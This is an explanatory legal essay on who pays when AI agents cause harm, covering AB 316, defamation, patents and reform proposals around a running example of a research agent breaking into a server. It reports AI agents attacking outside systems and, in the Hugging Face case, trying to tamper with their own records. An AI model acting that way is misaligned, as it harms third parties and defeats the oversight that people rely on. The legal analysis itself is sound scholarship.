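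Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers intentions. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people might otherwise be afraid to criticize politicians. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court gave similar protection to people prosecuted for making threats, because fear of punishment can also discourage lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear.

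Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list someone's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it was never going to check its sources. The company that trained the underlying model, the one that adapted it and the one that offered it to the public would each have duties suited to its role. A user who published the list would have to take reasonable steps to check it. That duty could become lighter if chatbots invented such things rarely enough for users to rely on their answers.

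Ayres and Balkin's argument about fear is weakened by the fact that the developer can still be afraid. If a company has to pay whenever it could reasonably have prevented a false statement about a politician, it may train its chatbot to avoid discussing politicians. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law gives speech the same protection whether it is protecting the speaker or the audience. But that would support protecting a chatbot's statements as much as a person's, and their rule protects the chatbot's statements less. This problem is specific to speech, because nothing valuable is lost if liability makes a laboratory more cautious about its agent breaking into servers.

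Objective standards also leave open who pays when the risk is 3%. Under a negligence standard, a company that acted reasonably would owe the stranger nothing. But their principle that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent implies something like vicarious liability here. They also list strict liability among the standards a court might use.

### California's Assembly Bill 316

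California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

On a strict view of existing law, this defence should have failed anyway. Software is an object, so it cannot take over a person's liability, and Air Canada failed when it tried to blame its chatbot. But a defendant could have tried a subtler version. When a third person deliberately does something unexpected, a court may treat that act, rather than the defendant's earlier carelessness, as the legal cause of the harm. A developer might have argued that its agent's decision to break in was such an act, but California no longer allows that argument.

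The statute expressly keeps other defences. A developer may present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. It may also rely on any other affirmative defence, such as that the plaintiff sued too late.

A defendant cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Judges will find it hard to separate these arguments because the same evidence could support both. The foreseeability argument should weaken as more incidents become public. After July 2026, for example, a developer can hardly say that it never imagined a model under test attacking an outside company.

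The statute also allows moral crumple zones, in which a person is blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. A developer that cannot blame the agent can still argue that the customer set it a careless task, or that the junior scientist should have noticed request number 212. Such arguments will often be fair, but that depends on how much the scientist could realistically have seen and stopped. A court would therefore need evidence of the number and speed of the requests as well as her signature.

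AB 316 does not create a new ground for liability. In the worked example, the stranger still loses $2 million when the risk is 3%, because the company's defence is that it acted reasonably, not that its agent acted alone. LASST cites the statute to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but will still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the hacking law requires. OpenAI may also argue that AB 316 does not apply to a nonprofit suing over an attack on somebody else, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

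### Which harms fall through

Some victims go without compensation because the law classifies an agent differently from the person it replaces. The clearest example is a stranger whose server is damaged by an agent that a laboratory ran carefully, with a 3% risk of such damage. If a human researcher had caused the damage within the scope of employment, the laboratory would have to pay. Calling the agent a product in every field of law would not help the stranger, because the usual test for a design defect, much like the test for negligence, weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The law would have to treat the agent like an employee for this purpose, or impose strict liability on whoever runs it.

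Offences that require intent have the same weakness. A company can be guilty through its staff, so replacing them with software removes the intent needed to convict it. The innocent man named in a false tip would lose his defamation claim for a similar reason. Here too, the problem arises because a rule written for people treats the system as an object. Legislators could fix it by holding companies to an objective standard. They would have more reason to hesitate about applying that standard to individual engineers, who could go to prison.

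Other harms would go uncompensated however the law classified the agent. A laboratory with $200,000 cannot pay a $2 million judgment, whether the court reaches it through strict liability, vicarious liability or negligence. Only insurance or another party could cover the rest. Similarly, a victim who cannot trace an agent to an owner has nobody to sue.

A victim may also be unable to prove what happened. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Harvard researchers in Farrar's article, describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Lopez reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own records. Rules that presume a defect or a causal link can help when evidence is missing, but they work equally well whether the law treats the agent as a product or as an employee.

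Small harms also go unanswered when no single victim has a claim worth bringing. False tips to a thousand police forces, for example, might waste months of work in total but little at any one force. Such cases fall to a regulator or an attorney general, who can seek penalties for the whole pattern of conduct.

Part of Matthias's original problem also remains. A court can order a careful developer to pay for an intrusion that nobody intended, leaving the victim no worse off than if a criminal had done it and paid. People who want someone to condemn may still be dissatisfied, because the developer may have done nothing worse than take a reasonable risk. Hugging Face's position is much easier, because it knows whose agents attacked it, their owner can afford to pay, and its chief executive has decided not to sue.

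## Proposals for treating AI systems consistently

A laboratory that replaces a researcher with an AI agent is not automatically liable for a break-in by the agent, as it would be for one by the researcher. It may also be unable to patent an idea that it could have patented if the researcher had come up with it. Some scholars want the law to treat the agent and the researcher alike. Others want a new account of what an AI system is, and still others would keep the present categories and fix the rules that fail.

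### Legal neutrality

Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who represented Thaler in Washington, proposes the most general rule. *The Reasonable Robot* (Abbott, 2020) argues that the law "should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". At present, a business may automate a job to save tax even though a person does it better. It may also avoid using an AI system that invents better than its staff because it could lose the patents. Abbott thinks such choices should depend on whether the person or the AI system does the work better.

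In *AI Legal Neutrality*, an extract from the book, Abbott calls neutrality a default that lawmakers can depart from for good reasons. They might prefer machines in a dangerous mine even if people dig more efficiently, or keep people in charge of identifying military targets even if an AI system does it better. Abbott opposes legal personhood for AI and does not claim that machines deserve equal treatment.

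In patent law, neutrality means that an invention qualifies on the same terms whether a person or a machine devised it. Abbott would name the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner, as Thaler asked, and he would treat copyright similarly. Once inventive machines are in common use, he would also have patent offices ask whether an idea would be obvious to someone using one, a stricter test that many human inventions might fail.

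Neutrality is less helpful on training, because it requires equal treatment for the same activity but doesn't specify which activities are the same. If training counts as reading, a developer should be free to train on any book it has bought. If training counts as copying books to build a commercial product, the developer should be treated like a person who photocopies books for that purpose. Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, calls neutrality a potentially dangerous default, partly because it relies so much on analogies and false equivalence.

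#### Judging what the system did

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes a rule for injuries caused by AI systems. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian is not liable, but on his reading of the law, the supplier of a self-driving car is strictly liable for the same collision. He worries that this difference discourages companies from introducing software that would kill fewer people. Under his rule, a supplier that proved its system safer on average than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence.

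Suppose a carmaker predicts one death for every 200 million miles its cars drive. If an injured person shows that the real figure is one for every 50 million, strict liability applies again. Only the overall average determines which rule applies, so a car that is ten times safer than a human driver overall but half as safe in rain would still qualify for the negligence rule, although its maker would probably lose a case about a crash in the rain.

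The court would then examine what the system did, not how the company designed it. If a crane operator carelessly drops a load, the operator is liable. If the crane itself breaks, its maker remains strictly liable, because no person could do a crane's job. But if software operating the crane drops the load, Abbott would judge the software by the same standard as a human operator. If it fell short of that standard, the supplier would pay, since software owns nothing.

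Abbott proposes that the law eventually judge people by the standard of computers. Once software drives more safely than people and is practical to use, a human driver who causes a crash that the software would have avoided would be negligent, even if they did their best. Negligence law already makes no allowance for people who are naturally clumsy, but most people can meet today's standard most of the time, while nobody might be able to meet the new one.

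Abbott's rule could have the opposite effect from the one he wants when the harm is a break-in. In the earlier example of a 3% risk of $2 million in damage, the developer would probably owe nothing under the usual test for a design defect, because the precaution cost more than the expected loss. Under Abbott's test, the court would compare the agent with a reasonable researcher, who does not break into servers, so the developer would owe the full $2 million. That helps the victim, but it gives the developer a reason not to prove that its agent is safer than a person.

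### Functional equivalence

Abbott's rule works best when a court can tell whether a person or a machine did the work. Mukherjee and Chang think courts often can't tell, because an agent adapts to its user's corrections while the user adapts to the agent's drafts. They doubt logs would solve the problem. A log records who wrote what and when, but it may not show that an idea in the agent's tenth draft came from a remark the user made on the second.

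The functional equivalence proposal applies when human and AI contributions can't be separated even with reasonable record-keeping. In those cases, the law would treat both contributions as equivalent and assign the rights and responsibilities to people.

- In copyright, the law would presume that the person who directed the work is its author. That person would have to keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the result. Clear evidence that the system had worked alone would defeat the presumption.
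- In patent law, the inventor would be whoever directed the research, checked the result and put the invention into practice. Applicants would have to disclose any material use of AI, which partly answers Abbott's worry about people taking false credit.
- In injury law, developers and the organisations that deploy AI could face strict liability for high-risk uses, reduced if they had followed good practice in testing and monitoring. For small, widespread harms, a fund could pay victims without proof of fault, as the US scheme for vaccine injuries does.

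The proposal's main advantage is that it treats similar work alike. Two laboratories might put the same effort into equally good reports, one by writing separate sections and the other by revising every paragraph with an agent. A rule that protects only identifiable human contributions favours the first laboratory because its work is easier to trace. Mukherjee and Chang reject a special rule for inseparable works because people would then argue about which works were inseparable.

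Their own proposal is open to the same argument, because it applies only after someone has decided that the contributions cannot be separated. They also suggest research that uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much of a work is due to its user's prompts. If that research succeeded, fewer works would count as inseparable.

In the break-in, by contrast, it may be clear from the logs that the agent chose to break in and that nobody asked it to. The victim's problem is then that no person was careless, and uncertainty about who contributed what is no reason to make anyone pay.

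Strict liability for the break-in therefore needs another justification. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that classifying an activity as high-risk is not enough. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would ask what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure against it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for market losses, which hit many clients at once and which nobody can insure against. The break-in is less clear, because the developer can make break-ins rarer and could probably insure against isolated ones, but a flaw shared by thousands of copies could produce many claims at once.

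### Evidence of human fault

In their paper on "Operational Agency", Mukherjee and Chang keep the existing rules on fault and propose a way to prove fault. They would let a court examine an AI system's behaviour almost as if it were a person's, but only to find out what the people behind the system chose.

| What the court examines | Possible evidence | What it may show about people |
|---|---|---|
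| The system's goals | What its training rewarded | What they intended |
| Its predictions | Risk scores and logged warnings | What they could have foreseen |
| Its safety design | Limits, tests and human checks | Whether they took reasonable care |

Rewarding a model for getting around copyright protections, for example, would suggest that the developer intended to infringe. Rewarding it for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang compare logged warnings to a manufacturer's internal safety studies, which courts already accept as evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

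An accident in October 2023 shows why the safety design matters. A driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. Its sensors had detected her, but its software misclassified the collision and began a routine for pulling over. A court could examine why that routine did not allow for a person under the car, without looking for a human driver to blame.

In copyright, the method would mainly help with infringement. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not choose to copy anything, and nobody can sue the agents, so the case may depend on what the developer trained them to do. The method would not change who counts as an author or inventor.

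Its weakest part is the evidence about foresight. Mukherjee and Chang would also consider the training data, so a developer who trained a model on accounts of a known danger could not claim ignorance of it. But a model trained on much of the internet has processed accounts of almost every known danger, which would make nearly any harm foreseeable. A warning logged minutes before the break-in would be far better evidence. A developer could avoid creating such evidence by not monitoring its agents, although a court could treat this as a fault in the safety design.

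Better evidence does not help a victim when everyone was careful. If the risk was 3%, an investigation might only confirm that the developer acted reasonably, and the server's owner would still bear the loss.

### Neither persons nor mere tools

Allen and Gamper (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, reject both legal personhood for AI and the view of AI systems as "mere tools". They analyse machine behaviour in terms of artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution. In the usual senses of these words, artifactuality is the fact that people made the system, affordance is what it enables its users to do, and agentivity is how far it acts by itself. Attribution is the legal step that connects its behaviour to a person.

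The first three headings would describe the research agent as a system that a developer built, that lets a small laboratory do the work of a larger one, and that chose the server without help. The word "tool" leaves out that important last fact, since a tool does not usually choose its target. But Allen and Gamper insist that a natural or legal person must ultimately be liable, so under the fourth heading a court would still have to choose between the developer and the laboratory.

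The proposal would vary the rule with the system's transparency, supervision and predictability. Ordinary fault rules would apply to some combinations and strict liability to others. Regulators would prohibit some uses. An opaque agent working unsupervised would be a natural candidate for strict liability. A company could not avoid that result by calling its agent a tool, but it could dispute the facts. For example, a laboratory whose junior scientist approves 300 requests an hour would say that its agent is closely supervised. The proposal covers liability, legal personality and public accountability, so it would not change copyright or patent ownership.

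Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner classify cases by how people use the AI system. Their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a different rule for each kind of use:

- If someone delegates a task to an AI system, that person or company would be liable for the system's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is for an employee's. The system would need a limited legal status as an assistant, but would not own property.
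- If people and an AI system work together so closely that nobody can separate their decisions, the law would treat them as a single enterprise. The businesses that control it and profit from it would share the liability.
- If many systems interact and nobody can identify the one that caused the harm, as might happen in a stock market crash driven by trading programs, a fund financed by the industry would pay.

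The first rule would fill the gap in liability that arises when a laboratory has been careful. The laboratory would pay even if the risk was 3%, because it delegated the research and breaking into a server is wrongful whatever precautions it took. The scheme also takes into account that an employer's liability is a poor model for a market crash with no identifiable culprit. Like Allen and Gamper's framework, it covers liability but not who owns a report or an enzyme.

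However, one agent can fall under all three rules in an afternoon. The research agent counts as an assistant when it orders chemicals, and as part of a joint enterprise when it and a scientist rewrite its report together. If it divides a search among thousands of other agents, anyone it harms may have to claim from the fund. A victim would have to work out which rule applied before knowing whom to sue, and each possible defendant would argue for the rule under which it paid least.

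### Separate labels and targeted repairs

The alternative is to let each field keep its own label and fix particular failures. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one label would work even within injury law. They think it would usually be unworkable to class all AI as a product, or all of it as a service. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the harm. This would go against a centuries-long trend of judges replacing special rules with a more uniform standard of care.

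The argument is stronger when it covers several fields. A legislature might let the owners of AI systems hold patents because it wants more investment in medicines. That reason has no bearing on who should pay for a break-in, so the legislature should be able to change one rule without the other. If the patent rule turned out badly, the mistake would affect only patents. Abbott accepts part of this argument, since he does not expect any single legal change to solve the problems in every field.

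Ordinary rules may also work better than they first appear to. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) argues that accident victims do not need drastic changes to liability law. Casey wants courts and legislators to make fault easier to establish. The title adapts a Latin maxim, "the thing speaks for itself", under which a court can infer carelessness from the accident alone.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a reform that closely fits the break-in. In product liability, a jury can sometimes infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. Ramakrishnan would extend this idea to negligence. If a model did something very similar to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company had been careless. The company could still describe its precautions, and the jury might find them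 reasonable.

Legislators can close other gaps. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that would presume an AI system had whatever state of mind a claim required, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. In the earlier example of a false tip to the police, this could help the innocent man, who would otherwise have to prove that someone at Anthropic knew the tip was false. But it is less clear how a defendant could rebut a presumption about the mind of a system that may not have one. California's AB 316, which removes the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, avoids this problem but helps victims less.

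Targeted fixes tend to come only after someone has been hurt, and each covers only the problem its drafters had in mind. They also leave software's advantage over staff in place unless a legislature addresses it directly. A short statute could make anyone who deploys an AI agent liable as if an employee had done the same thing. But the reason for passing it would be Abbott's argument that replacing a person with a machine should not by itself change who pays.

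Ramakrishnan also identifies a problem that no liability rule can solve. Society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own systems, but the risk of being sued gives them a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government institutions or independent experts to investigate those dangers before they cause harm. This concern is especially strong for Operational Agency, because under that method a developer's own risk warnings can become evidence against the developer.

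### Neutrality and separate treatment in the laboratory

Abbott's neutrality and separate treatment by field lead to different results in the running example. The table assumes that the enzyme meets the other requirements for a patent, that the break-in carried a 3% risk, and that courts have adopted Ramakrishnan's repair but no new statute applies.

| What the agent did | Legal neutrality | Separate treatment |
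|---|---|---|
| Wrote the report | Copyright belongs to the agent's owner | Copyright covers only what people wrote or creatively arranged |
| Proposed an enzyme that a scientist merely recognized as valuable | Patent belongs to the agent's owner | Unclear |
| Invented an enzyme that no person had read about | Patent belongs to the agent's owner | No inventor, so no patent |
| Broke into the server | Developer pays $2 million | Jury decides whether anyone was careless |

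Under neutrality, the report and the enzyme would have an owner, but it might not be the laboratory. The developer owns the agent and sells access to it, so the laboratory would need a contract that transferred the rights. A small laboratory might have little power to negotiate one. Under separate treatment, the parts of the report that the agent wrote would have no owner, and neither would any enzyme that nobody could patent.

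The two approaches lead to different results for the break-in mainly when the developer has been careful. If the risk was 6%, leaving out the precaution was negligent, so the developer would pay under either approach. If the risk was 3%, a jury could find that leaving it out was reasonable. In that case, the developer would still pay under Abbott's test, but the server's owner would bear the whole loss under separate treatment.
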